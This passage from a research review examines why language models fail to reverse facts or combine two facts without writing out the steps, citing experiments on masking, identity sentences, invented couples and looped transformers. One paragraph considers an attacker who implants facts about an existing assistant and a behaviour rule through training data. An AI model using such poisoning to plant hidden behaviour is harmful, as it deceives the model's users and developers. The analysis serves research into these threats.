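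Jeon and colleagues tested this with one-layer models that saw letter pairs in only one order. Models trained left to right scored 0% in reverse, while models trained with masking scored between 34% and 56%, depending on the length of the text. The researchers then changed only how the masked models encode position. With a method that mixes position into each word's contribution, reverse accuracy fell to 11.5% and 27.8% at two text lengths. With a method that adds a distance penalty to attention, reverse accuracy rose to over 99%. The training objective can't be the whole explanation, because it was the same for all of these masked models. The researchers also trained LLaDA, a large diffusion model, on facts about parents and children in one order. The probability of the correct reverse answer rose steadily but stayed below that of the forward answer.

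The theory explains how a model can use one link, from company to name, in two word orders, but it does not connect that link to the reverse one, from name to company. The model stores the reverse link as a separate entry in its weights and learns it from other examples, in which the company is hidden.

### The identity bridge

Reversed text and masking both give the model examples in which A is the answer to B. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) claim to have avoided this by adding sentences that seem to carry no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". Lin, Chen and Xu had proposed such sentences in 2025 to help with two-hop questions.

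Identity sentences might help because of weight sharing, which the toy table leaves out. In the one-layer model that Ma and colleagues analyse, the weight table is the product of two smaller sets of weights, so its entries cannot change independently. Gradient descent on such a model favours tables with a low nuclear norm, a measure that is small for matrices with a simple structure. If the model trains only on facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob", the simplest table gives every woman the same score for being Bob's wife, which is the reversal curse. With identity sentences added, the table must also link each person to themselves, and the simplest table that does this links Bob to Alice more strongly than to anyone else.

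The proof depends on the assumption that "wife" is represented as the exact opposite of "husband", which in effect builds into the model the fact that the two relations are inverses. The researchers defend this as an idealised version of what pretraining teaches.

To test the idea in a real model, they fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.2 with one billion weights on 100 randomly matched couples. The plain identity sentences failed. The model never learned to name the wives, and for about 60% of the husbands it answered with the husband's own name. A reworded version did much better. Its training data contained three kinds of questions and answers, with the first repeated six times:

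- The name of Alice's husband is Bob.
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

When asked for Bob's wife, the model was right about 50% of the time, compared with about 0% after training on the forward facts alone. Guessing at random among 100 women would be right only 1% of the time, so chance doesn't explain the improvement.

The result is also fragile. Accuracy was close to 100% when the names were single-token numbers, but fell to 10% for names of three tokens. Accuracy also depended on weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training. The highest score was 55%, and a lower weight decay setting gave 12%. Early in training, the model learned to copy the name it had just read, and it never fully stopped doing so.

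The version that worked is more like the other remedies than its name suggests, because training on "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" also gives the model practice at predicting the wife. But unlike the other remedies, it requires the model to make a real inference. The model is never shown "Bob" followed by "Alice", so it has to work out that whatever is true of Alice's husband is true of Bob, because both have the name Bob.

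### One fact or two

Coda-Forno and colleagues examined what the successful remedies have in common by comparing ordinary training with two kinds of masking. The first was standard masked training, mostly with BERT, an older model designed for it. The second adapts masking to left-to-right models such as Gemma 3. Each example contains a sentence with some words hidden, followed by the complete sentence, and the loss covers only the complete one. The model therefore reads the company before it has to predict the name, even though the name comes first in the sentence.

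Both kinds improved reverse accuracy. The researchers then repeated the training without ever hiding the source, the item that comes first in the forward fact. Anything else could still be hidden.

| Test | Masked training | Masking for left-to-right models | Source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense things | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
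| Fictitious celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The fall to 0% in every test is strong evidence that the missing prediction causes the reversal curse. Two-way attention and practice at filling in blanks don't help if the source is never one of the blanks. It also isn't enough for the source to be an answer to other questions, because ordinary training still failed on the simple artificial facts, where it was.

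On the artificial facts, standard masked training succeeded consistently only when it sometimes hid the target as well as the source. The left-to-right models had some success with any version of training that sometimes hid the source.

A model does not have to practise predicting A from B by name, since the identity bridge worked about half the time without that practice. The result still fits a looser version of the claim, that the model has to practise predicting A from something it can connect to B.

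Coda-Forno and colleagues also tested whether the models store a single fact that serves both directions. They recorded the internal activity at the point where the model produces its answer, then compared each fact with its reverse. The two were far apart, and in the left-to-right models a fact was no closer to its reverse than to an arbitrary fact. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise the change from a fact to its reverse, which should be similar across facts if models had a general operation for reversing them. The classifier could not reliably distinguish this change from the change to some other fact (an unrelated one in the left-to-right models, and one about the same source in the masked models). They conclude that the models store a separate entry for each direction.

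This part of the evidence is weaker than the experiment with hidden sources. The distances are averages over only 20 facts, and the classifier could detect only linear patterns, as the researchers acknowledge. Where they measured may also matter, because a model about to write "Latent AI" and one about to write "Pangolin" should differ at that point even if both are drawing on the same stored fact.

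Work on editing facts supports the same conclusion. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, edited facts in two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, by altering their weights. They found that the internal signal a model uses to look up a fact depends on which of the fact's two items is in the question. Editing methods carried over from left-to-right models changed the forward answer but not the reverse one. Guo and colleagues therefore calculated a separate change for each direction, which raised accuracy on reverse questions from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream.

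There is therefore little evidence that a remedy gives a model one fact it can use in both directions. The identity bridge comes closest, because the model gets the reverse answer without seeing the two names in that order. But in the one-layer theory behind it, the link from Alice to Bob and the link from Bob to Alice are still in different parts of the weight table, and the extra sentences only cause training to fill in both. A model that answers correctly in both directions may still store two separate facts, so a later correction to one could leave the other unchanged.

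## Can a model combine two facts it read in different documents?

A language model usually can't combine two implanted facts that it read in different documents unless it writes out the steps. In the best-controlled experiment, models recalled each fact but did no better than chance on questions that needed both. They did better if both facts had appeared in one document, if both were in the prompt, or if one was a natural fact rather than an implanted one. The models in the experiments described here had to answer immediately, without chain of thought.

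### The compositionality gap

Ofir Press and colleagues measured this failure in 2023 and named it the compositionality gap. If a model can't say in which city Russ's spouse was born, it may simply not know whom Russ married. The gap therefore counts only the questions for which the model knows both facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, define it as the share of these two-hop questions that the model still gets wrong:

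gap = P(two-hop answer wrong | both one-hop answers right)

Press and colleagues found a large gap in several models. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) note in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* that the gap persisted in models with up to 175 billion weights.

This definition rules out ignorance of either fact as the cause of a wrong answer. But a model could still answer correctly without combining the facts, so the true rate of failure to combine them could be higher than the measured gap.

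### How a model can be right without combining anything

Suppose someone asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. To answer by combining two facts, a model would recall that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Games that year. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) describes two shortcuts that avoid this. Johansson's name often appears near "United States" in training text, so a model may have linked the two directly. The United States is also a common answer to questions about countries, so a model may guess it without using her name. A model may also have read the answer to the whole question and memorised it.

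Shortcuts of this kind were available for most of the questions that Press and colleagues had used, which asked for facts such as the calling code or capital of a celebrity's country. Yang and colleagues searched Dolma, a public collection of training text, and found the celebrity and the answer together at least once for 85% of the 8,693 questions. The share was 100% for questions about capitals but only 21% for questions about the country's name in Urdu. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of reasoning, though these results don't prove that any model used a shortcut.

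Yang and colleagues then built SOCRATES, a test designed to exclude shortcuts. They took pairs of linked facts from Wikidata, a public database, choosing kinds of facts that are well known separately but that people rarely combine. They removed every question whose starting item and answer appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion public documents, which left 7,232 questions.

To catch guesses, they also asked each model the question again with key information missing, for example with "the person" in place of Johansson's name. If the model still answered correctly, they discarded the question for that model. They also discarded answers in which the model wrote out the bridge entity, such as "1984", before the final answer. They define a model's latent composability as the share of the remaining questions it answered correctly, counting only those for which it knew both facts.

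The best of the 41 models they tested had low overall scores, with 8.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 7.6% for GPT-4o. But the scores depended heavily on the kind of bridge entity:

| Bridge entity | Example question | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | What is the anthem of the country where this university is? | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year this person was born? | 6.7% | 5.7% |

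The overall scores are close to the scores for years because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions have a year as the bridge. Only 166 have a country, so the high scores for countries come from a small number of questions. An average over two-hop questions is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what kinds of questions it includes. Yang and colleagues speculate that models do well with countries because pretraining text often presents facts about countries together or already combined.

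Yang and colleagues also built a similar set of questions without these precautions, and average composability on it was about three times as high. They couldn't inspect the training data of most of the models, so some shortcuts may remain despite the precautions. But they had all the training data for OLMo 7B, an open model, and confirmed that the starting item and the answer never appeared together in that data. OLMo learned both facts for 110 questions that it was unlikely to answer by guessing, and at some point in its training it answered 13 of these two-hop questions correctly. In 12 of those cases, it learned the two single facts before the combined answer. This is good evidence that ordinary pretraining can teach a model to combine natural facts, but OLMo rarely did so.

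### Invented couples

Balesni and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown training data by inventing the facts, as Berglund and colleagues had done for the reversal curse. They created 693 triplets, each with a person, that person's spouse, and the spouse's birth city. In one, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing.

They split the triplets into two groups:

- For 450 triplets, the training data contained both single facts and the two-hop question, answered both with and without chain of thought. These examples were there to teach the model how to combine facts.
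- For the other 243, the training data contained only the single facts. The researchers held back the two-hop questions for the test.

With 30 paraphrases of each question and answer, this made 68,580 training examples. Every example about a single fact gave it in the same direction as the two-hop question, from Russ to Hay or from Hay to Showing, so the reversal curse can't explain a failure.

The researchers fine-tuned four models: Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. All four learned the single facts but stayed at chance on the held-out two-hop questions. The models had practised on 450 other triplets and the prompt contained 20 worked examples, so unfamiliarity with the format did not cause the failure.

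Balesni and colleagues also checked whether Llama and Qwen had learned something too weak to show up in their answers. They compared the loss on the correct cities with the loss on the same cities shuffled among the questions. The two losses were nearly identical throughout training, so the models gave "Showing" about the same probability as a random city from the test.

The 450 examples of combined facts had no measurable effect on this result. Llama's accuracy stayed at chance when the researchers removed all the two-hop examples from training, and when they removed only those with chain of thought. Two interventions on the model's internals did not help either.

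In a different task, models can sometimes infer a hidden fact from examples scattered across many documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on the distances between "City 50337" and known cities. The model could often work out that the city was Paris, but such inferences were unreliable on harder tasks.

### Facts that appear together

Balesni and colleagues next put both facts about a couple in the same training document, with the marriage first and the birthplace second. Llama's accuracy on the held-out questions rose above zero.

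The model may not have combined the facts, however. A document that mentions Russ and then Showing trains the model to predict "Showing" in a text about Russ, and this direct link is enough to answer the question. Balesni and colleagues suggest this explanation. They also put other material between the two facts. Remarks about the couple's heights and hobbies made little difference. Facts about three other couples lowered accuracy but left it above chance. Facts about ten other couples reduced accuracy to chance, although the loss was still slightly lower than for random answers.

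The result with three other couples doesn't settle whether the model was reasoning. A model that had learned only which four cities appeared in the same document as Russ could beat chance by choosing among those instead of the whole list. Ruling this out would require showing that the model chose the correct city, Showing, more often than the other three in the document.

Llama also scored above zero without any fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts, mixed in random order with facts about ten other couples. In that setting, it can attend to both facts at once.

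But having the facts in the prompt doesn't make combining them easy. In later work on models of up to eight billion weights, Allen-Zhu and Li used a prompt of seven short sentences. Three gave people's birth years, three said that one person was born in the same year as another, and the last asked a question. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Only the eight-billion-weight transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. Models reverse a fact in the prompt almost perfectly, so recall doesn't seem to be the only difficulty with two-hop questions.

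### One implanted fact and one natural fact

The clearest success came when Balesni and colleagues taught a model only one of the two facts. They made up 17 sets of about 20 facts that connected fictional people to real things, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on these facts alone, then asked questions such as who created her favourite language, which also required something the model already knew.

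Llama recalled the implanted facts more than 99% of the time and the natural facts about 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, and its loss was well below the loss for shuffled answers. If it answered two-hop questions correctly only when it knew the natural fact, it succeeded on about 31% of the questions for which it knew both facts (0.20 ÷ 0.65). Results varied a lot across question types.

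This is strong evidence that a model can combine facts from separate documents without writing out the steps. Nadia doesn't exist, so no pretraining document could have connected her with Scala's creator. The result also shows that fine-tuning can teach a model a fact in a form it can use in latent reasoning. Fine-tuning alone therefore can't explain the failure with the invented couples.

Balesni and colleagues found the contrast surprising and did not explain it. They trained somewhat differently here, with 20 passes through the data and no paraphrases, but preliminary experiments suggested that such differences were not the reason. They tested only cases where the implanted fact comes first and the natural fact second, so their results don't show whether a model can go from a natural fact to an implanted one.

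### Practice at combining facts

Another possible explanation is that a model learns to combine facts about something only if its training text has already combined facts about it. Ordinary text does this for well-known things, but nobody has written such text about Hay. For instance, an article might mention the population of a singer's home country without naming the country.

Karmim and colleagues tested this by pretraining small models from scratch. They generated biographies of 100,000 fictional people, based on those of Allen-Zhu and Li, and gave each person one friend and one enemy so that they could ask two-hop questions such as "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?" They divided the people into two groups of 50,000, and each person's friend and enemy came from the same group as that person. The training data included ordinary biographies of everyone, but only one group, the exposed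 people, also appeared in text that combined facts.

Without any combined text, the models answered up to 97% of one-hop questions about the unexposed people but only about 1% of two-hop questions. Models with 124 million, 354 million and 774 million weights did equally badly on the two-hop questions. Fine-tuning on two-hop questions about one group raised accuracy to 8% for that group and left the other at 1%. Fine-tuning all the weights raised accuracy to 99% for the first group, but the model then lost almost all the single facts about the second.

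The researchers then tried several kinds of combined text in pretraining. Some sentences left out the bridge entity ("Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford") and some named it ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford"). They also wrote the same facts as structured data listing an entity, a relation and a value. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the models on two-hop questions about three quarters of the exposed people, and tested them on the remaining quarter and on the unexposed people. The table gives two-hop accuracy for their main model, a version of GPT-2.

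| Combined text in pretraining | Exposed people | Unexposed people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sentences, friend or enemy named | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Sentences, friend or enemy not named | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Sentences, both kinds | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Structured data, friend or enemy not named | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| Sentences and structured data, both kinds | 0.76 | 0.01 |

No mixture helped with the unexposed people, whose scores stayed between 0.01 and 0.02. A model of the same size with a Llama-like design showed the same pattern, scoring at most 0.78 for exposed people and 0.02 for the others.

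Some of the mixtures also made the models worse at recalling single facts, because the combined text replaced ordinary biographies in training. In one case, one-hop accuracy for the unexposed people fell to 0.37. But this loss doesn't explain the two-hop scores for those people. When Karmim and colleagues counted only the questions for which a model knew both facts, the success rate for unexposed people was still 0.00 with every mixture.

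The scores for exposed people are harder to interpret. "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" is itself the answer to a two-hop question, so a model that read it could have memorised it as a single fact about Marcus. Three details suggest that this is largely what happened:

- Sentences that named the friend didn't help. In those sentences, the model can predict "Ashford" from what it knows about Delia Crane, so training gives it little reason to link Ashford to Marcus.
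- Knowing both single facts didn't help either. With the best mixture, accuracy was 0.76 over all the questions about exposed people but 0.60 on those for which the model knew both facts. If the model had been combining the facts, the second figure should have been higher.
- Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 0.01 to 0.02 for everyone.

Karmim and colleagues also think that their models learned associations specific to each person rather than a reusable way of combining facts. Their experiment is therefore strong evidence that the skill didn't spread to unexposed people, but weak evidence that the models combined facts about the exposed people.

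Putting two facts in one document doesn't guarantee that a model can answer a question that needs both. The sentences that named the friend put both facts in the same document, yet accuracy stayed at 0.02. Llama, however, scored above zero on the invented couples after reading both facts about a couple together. The models differ greatly in size and training, and either difference could explain the different results.

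### Which fact needs the practice

The unexposed people in Karmim and colleagues' experiment had no practice of any kind, so it can't show whether both facts need practice. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the two facts separately. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on facts about abstract symbols, showing it every fact on its own. Some facts, which I will call practised, also appeared in training examples that combined two facts. The test used combinations the model had never seen.

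| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect after long training |
| Not practised | Practised | Improved later in training |
| Practised | Not practised | Near chance |
| Not practised | Not practised | Near chance |

This model did combine facts, since the correct answers were not in its training data. But it succeeded only when it had already used the second fact for a second step in training.

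The same rule would account for the results of Balesni and colleagues. Their models failed on the held-out couples, for which Hay's birthplace had never served as a second step. Pretraining text may well have used the fact that Martin Odersky created Scala as a second step, and Llama sometimes succeeded there, although the fact about Nadia was new. The rule might also explain why models do better with countries than with years. However, nobody has checked the pretraining data for such examples, and a model trained only on symbols may behave differently from a large model trained on ordinary text.

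If the rule does hold for large models, it matters which of the two facts an attacker has to implant. In the Pangolin example, both are implanted, as with the invented couples. If an attacker instead described an existing assistant, the model would already know which company makes it, and only the rule about its behaviour would be new. The implanted fact would then come second, whereas it came first in the arrangement that worked for Nadia. The results with symbols suggest that the model would fail to combine the two facts unless its training text also used the behaviour rule as a second step.

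The failure also depends on the design of the network. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, created two separate worlds of 500 entities each. They trained models on all the single facts from both worlds, but on combined facts from only one. An ordinary eight-layer transformer never answered more than 1.2% of two-hop questions about the other world. They also designed a network for the task that carries the bridge entity from one pass through its layers to a second pass. It answered almost all of these questions when trained to predict only the final answers. With the usual training on every token, its accuracy peaked at 78% on average and then declined, ending between 14% and 86% across training runs.

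## Why do models fail to combine facts they can each recall?

To answer a two-hop question through latent reasoning, a model has to look up two facts in sequence during a single pass through its layers. This can fail if the first lookup finishes too late or produces a result in a form that the later layers can't use. In small models, researchers have traced the failure, which involves both problems, to later layers that never learned to look up the second fact because nothing in training required them to.

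### One question, layer by layer

A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. Every layer updates these states. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms the result. Balesni and colleagues note that earlier research suggests a model stores each fact mostly in the feed-forward networks of a few neighbouring layers. Each layer has its own weights, so the model can retrieve a fact stored only in layer 10 only at that layer.

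Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, traced two-hop questions through six Llama and Pythia models with about 7 to 70 billion weights. One of their questions was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", for which the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To find out what a hidden state represented, they copied it into another prompt, which led the model to name and describe whatever entity the state contained. They found this sequence:

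1. In the early layers, the hidden state at "Imagine" comes to represent John Lennon.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries information about him to the last token, "is".
3. In the later layers, the hidden state at "is" comes to represent Yoko Ono.

When Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 9 on average and the answer around layer 14. The method detected the bridge entity in only 46% of those cases. It can miss entities that are present, but the model may also have reached some answers without using the bridge entity.

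### Too late

Suppose a model identifies Lennon at layer 20, but the fact about his wife is stored in layer 10. The forward pass cannot return to an earlier layer, so the model fails to combine the two facts even though it has both.

To test this, Biran and colleagues looked at questions that a model got wrong even though it could recall both facts. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared later in these failures than in the successes (layer 11.9 on average, compared with 8.9), and information started moving to the last token earlier (layer 7.5, compared with 10.2). The model seems to have passed on the result of the first lookup before that lookup was complete. But the delay was tiny in Llama 2 7B, and in two of the six models the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failures.

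Their stronger evidence comes from a technique they call back-patching. They took a hidden state from a later layer, ran the same prompt again and inserted the state at an earlier layer, so that it passed through the layers in between a second time. At least one choice of layers produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and which token they patched.

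This suggests that early layers often hold something that the later ones lack. But a question counted as fixed if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 such pairs, so luck could explain some of the successes. Biran and colleagues don't present back-patching as a practical remedy, since nobody knows in advance which pair to use.

### In the wrong form

Balesni and colleagues suggest a different explanation, based on their invented couples. Training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches the model to produce a hidden state that makes "Hay" likely to come next. Training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to look up a birthplace when "Hay" appears in the input. To answer a two-hop question, the model must look up the birthplace from the first kind of state, but it has only learned to do so from the state produced when "Hay" is in the input, and training on the two facts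 separately does nothing to make these states alike.

They offer this format explanation as speculation, and the barrier can't be universal. In the back-patching experiment, early layers could often use a state that a later layer had produced. Llama also sometimes named the creator of Nadia's favourite programming language, although it had learned "Scala" only as an output during fine-tuning. If the format explanation is right, Llama must have learned during pretraining to use that output as the start of another lookup.

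### Two repairs that failed

Balesni and colleagues tried to fix both problems in Llama 3 8B. To correct the order of the facts, they trained only layers 0–12 on the marriages and only layers 12–24 on the birthplaces. They then trained all the layers on two-hop questions about the practice couples, and repeated the cycle. Accuracy on the held-out couples stayed at chance. The loss fell slightly but remained close to the loss for random answers.

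Accuracy at chance is hard to explain by layer order even without this intervention. Under that explanation, the model can combine two facts only if the first is stored in an earlier layer than the second. If training spreads facts evenly over the layers, this should be true about half the time, so two-hop accuracy should be about 50%, or higher if the model stores some facts in more than one place. Accuracy on the invented couples was far lower.

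The 50% figure depends on facts being spread evenly across the layers. If training puts nearly all facts in the same few layers, the first lookup will usually finish too late for the second. The experiment with forced order was meant to rule this out, but it did so imperfectly because the last stage of training updated every layer, and training in stages also made the model worse at recalling single facts. Even so, the two arguments together make it unlikely that layer order alone caused the failure with the couples. Timing could still cause many of the failures on natural facts, the kind Biran and colleagues studied.

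The second repair rewarded the model for finding the bridge entity. Balesni and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

L = L_LM + c · L_aux

Here L_LM is the usual loss for predicting text, c is a small constant, and L_aux measures how poorly the hidden state at layer 10 represents the bridge entity. In one version, the state had to predict the word "Hay", as an output would. In the other, it had to resemble the model's input vector for "Hay", which is close to the form the state would need under the format explanation.

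Neither version improved two-hop accuracy, but the experiment can't show what Llama would do with the bridge entity in the right form at the right layer. L_aux fell to zero on the training questions but stayed near chance on the held-out ones, so the model had learned the right state for each training couple without learning to find the bridge entity for a new couple. L_aux also didn't train later layers to use the bridge entity.

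### What very long training teaches

Small models trained from scratch give a clearer picture because researchers control every fact in the training data. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, invented a world of 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts, each linking one entity to another by one of 200 relations. They trained an eight-layer model based on GPT-2 on all the single facts and on many two-hop combinations drawn from only 95% of them. The other 5% were therefore unpractised, in the terms of the previous section.

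Wang and colleagues trained a model that answered over 99% of its training examples correctly after about 14,000 steps. Until then, it had answered at most 9.2% of new combinations of practised facts correctly. They kept training it on the same data, and after about 50 times as many steps, its accuracy on these combinations was almost perfect. Generalisation that appears long after a model has fitted its training data is called grokking. The model never learned to combine unpractised facts, even after two million steps.

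Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much the model has to store. It can memorise every combination, or it can learn to chain facts. With 7.2 training combinations for each practised fact, memorising requires

40,000 + 273,600 = 313,600 items

To chain facts, the model needs every fact in its lower layers and a second copy, in its upper layers, of each fact that serves as a second step. That is at most 2 × 40,000 = 80,000 items. The model memorises first because that is quicker to learn. Weight decay then slowly favours chaining because it needs less storage. Consistent with this account, grokking came sooner with more combinations per fact and with stronger weight decay. Adding more facts while keeping the number of combinations per fact fixed did not speed it up in the same way.

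The same account explains why the model fails on unpractised facts. Training rewards storing a second copy of a fact only if the fact serves as a second step, and these facts never did. Wang and colleagues found from the hidden states that the model still identified the bridge entity by layer 5. That was early enough for a second lookup, but the remaining layers did not contain the second fact.

A comparison task supports this explanation. When the model had to compare two entities, for instance by age, it succeeded even with facts it had never used in a comparison. Neither lookup depends on the other, so the model can retrieve both ages at once in its lower layers and needs only one copy of each fact. The failure therefore arises when one lookup depends on the result of the other, not whenever the model uses two facts in one pass.

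### What the upper layers learn instead

Zhang and colleagues (August 2026) used the same kind of symbolic world. Their main finding, described in the previous section, was that success depends on whether the second fact is practised. They also examined what the upper layers learn from a single fact.

Zhang and colleagues found that the upper layers learn very little about looking up facts, because on single-fact questions the lower layers have already found the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output. To check this, they blocked attention in layers 6–8. Accuracy barely changed when they blocked attention between the relation and the entity in single-fact questions, but it fell almost to zero when they blocked attention between the second relation and the bridge entity in two-hop questions. The upper layers therefore have to perform a lookup in two-hop questions that they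 never perform in single-fact questions.

Another experiment shows why the first fact needs less practice. Zhang and colleagues replaced the hidden state for a bridge entity with the state that a different fact had produced for the same entity. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. Later the model could use the replacement, which means it had come to represent an entity the same way whichever fact led to it. This happened first with states from practised facts and later with states from unpractised ones, and each time accuracy on the corresponding two-hop questions rose too. Once the representations match, the model can combine a new first fact with a second step it already knows.

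If the upper layers lack the second fact in a usable form, teaching it to them should help. Zhang and colleagues trained only those layers on the unpractised facts, giving them hidden states as input instead of words. Accuracy on the questions the model had been failing rose substantially, even though the training included no new two-hop examples. This is the most direct evidence for their explanation, at least in a model of this kind.

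It also raises the question of why Balesni and colleagues failed when they put the second fact in Llama's later layers. One difference is that their training on birthplaces started from the word "Hay", not from the state that the model produces when it works out Russ's spouse. Zhang and colleagues similarly taught the upper layers of a small model the facts from the vectors for input words. Accuracy was nearly 100% on questions where only the second fact was unpractised, but about 4% where both were. Both facts about each of Llama's held-out couples were also unpractised, so the two models failed on the same kind of question. The models are too different for this to prove a common cause.

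### Networks that reuse their layers

A model would not need a second copy of each fact if it could use the first copy twice. A looped network, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, sends its hidden states through the same layers repeatedly:

h⁽ʳ⁺¹⁾ = f(h⁽ʳ⁾)

Here h⁽ʳ⁾ stands for the hidden states after r passes, and f is the block of layers, which uses the same weights on each pass. Repeating the block solves the timing problem, because once the first pass finds a bridge entity, the second can use it to look up a fact stored in any of the layers.

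Looping also addresses the format problem. The same weights have to process both input words and the results of earlier passes, so training pushes the two into a common form. Zhang and colleagues compared two states for the same bridge entity. They took one from one layer into the second pass, and the other from one layer into the first pass when the entity was an input word. The similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, was 0.81 in a looped model and −0.003 at the same layers of an ordinary model.

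Wang and colleagues had already found in 2024 that sharing weights between the lower and upper halves of their model let it combine facts it had not practised combining, though it learned this slowly. Zhang and colleagues tested two designs of looped model, on symbols and on real facts from Wikidata written in natural language. The table gives accuracy on two-hop questions.

| Design | Facts | Only second fact unpractised | Both facts unpractised |
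|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Symbols | 97% | 84% |
| Llama | Symbols | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-2 | Wikidata | 79% | 66% |
| Llama | Wikidata | 74% | 62% |

With ordinary training, the GPT-2 design scored near chance on both kinds of question about symbols. The size of the improvement is less certain than it appears from the table, because elsewhere in the paper Zhang and colleagues report that the looped model scored about 60% on questions where both facts are unpractised. A looped model with only four layers scored about 10% on those questions, and deeper ones did better.

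In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) ruled out the possibility that these gains come from extra computation instead of shared weights. In a symbolic world of the same size, they compared a four-layer block used twice with an ordinary eight-layer model, which does the same amount of computation. The looped model learned to combine unpractised facts, while the ordinary one stayed at zero accuracy however long they trained it. Using the block four times cut the training needed from about 7,000 passes through the data to about 2,000. The skill appeared only after the model had almost perfect accuracy on new combinations of practised facts.

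Kohli and colleagues also tested longer chains, in a smaller world of 200 entities and 10 relations. A model trained with eight passes per question learned to chain up to 16 facts. With more passes at test time, it could chain up to 24. Too many passes made its answers worse, an effect they call overthinking.

Their models trained only on the final answer to each question, whereas language models normally train on every token. This difference may matter a great deal, because Zhang and Chen's two-pass network became unreliable when trained on every token. It is unclear whether looping would work as well in ordinary pretraining.

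### Changing the data instead

An ordinary network can also learn to combine facts it has not practised combining if its training data presents them differently. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, October 2026) showed this with an eight-layer model based on GPT-2.

A two-hop question in these symbolic worlds consists of an entity, a first relation and a second relation. The model forms the bridge entity at the second position, and the second relation is at the third. A single fact has its entity at the first position and its relation at the second, so it never appears where the second lookup takes place. Venuto and Venuto added a copy of every fact with a meaningless symbol in front, which moves the entity and relation to the second and third positions. In a world of 200 entities and 20 relations, this raised accuracy on combinations of unpractised facts from near zero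 to full accuracy.

Besides the shifted facts, the model needed training on two-hop examples built from the practised facts, and on the practised facts themselves in shifted form. Venuto and Venuto hypothesize that the common format lets the model treat new facts like those it has already learned to chain. Identity sentences, which had helped with reversal, did not help when they replaced the two-hop examples. In the original world of 2,000 entities, accuracy on the unpractised facts rose but had not reached 100% when training ended.

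This is good evidence that the failure depends on how training presents the facts and isn't built into ordinary transformers. But the method relies on every question having the same three-symbol form. Ordinary sentences don't put the second step at a fixed position, so the method may not work for natural language.

### From symbols to large models

There are good reasons to think we can learn something about large models from the small ones. Biran and colleagues found the same order of lookups in Llama and Pythia, which had learned real facts from ordinary text. The rule that the second fact needs practice also fits Llama's results with the couples and with Nadia. Larger versions of Wang and colleagues' model learned in fewer steps but showed the same pattern.

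Symbolic models also differ greatly from large language models. A symbolic model is trained on the same few facts thousands of times, in a rigid format, with each fact appearing in many combinations. Zhang and colleagues estimate that grokking requires about 5.4 combinations per practised fact, and they cite a commonly used set of real two-hop questions that has about 0.5. To get enough combinations from Wikidata, they had to extract a dense cluster of facts around 100 well-connected people. Large models also have many more layers and may store a fact in several places, so a second copy could exist without any practice. Venuto and Venuto expect the stages of a lookup to be harder to separate in such models.

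The small experiments therefore show what can cause the failure, but not how often it does in large models. Their percentages shouldn't be applied to large models.

They also give some reason to doubt that the most striking failure in a large model shows a limit of the model itself. In Balesni and colleagues' training data, each practice couple supplied two single facts and one combination of them, or 0.5 combinations per fact. If the threshold from the symbolic models applied to Llama, that would be far too few for it to learn to chain facts, and it would fail on the held-out couples whatever its limits. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that their ratio may have been too low, but add that ordinary pretraining text may not contain enough combinations either. A better test would be to teach a large model a new fact, use that fact as the second step in many training questions, and then ask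 a question whose first step is a fact the model had never combined with any other.

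## Does reasoning in writing remove the two limits?

Writing out the steps removes most of the two-hop limit, even for implanted facts that a model can't otherwise combine. It also helps with reverse questions about natural facts, but it doesn't seem to create the missing link from B to A. A model can instead generate possible answers and check each one in the forward direction, which works only if the right answer is among them.

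### Two easy lookups

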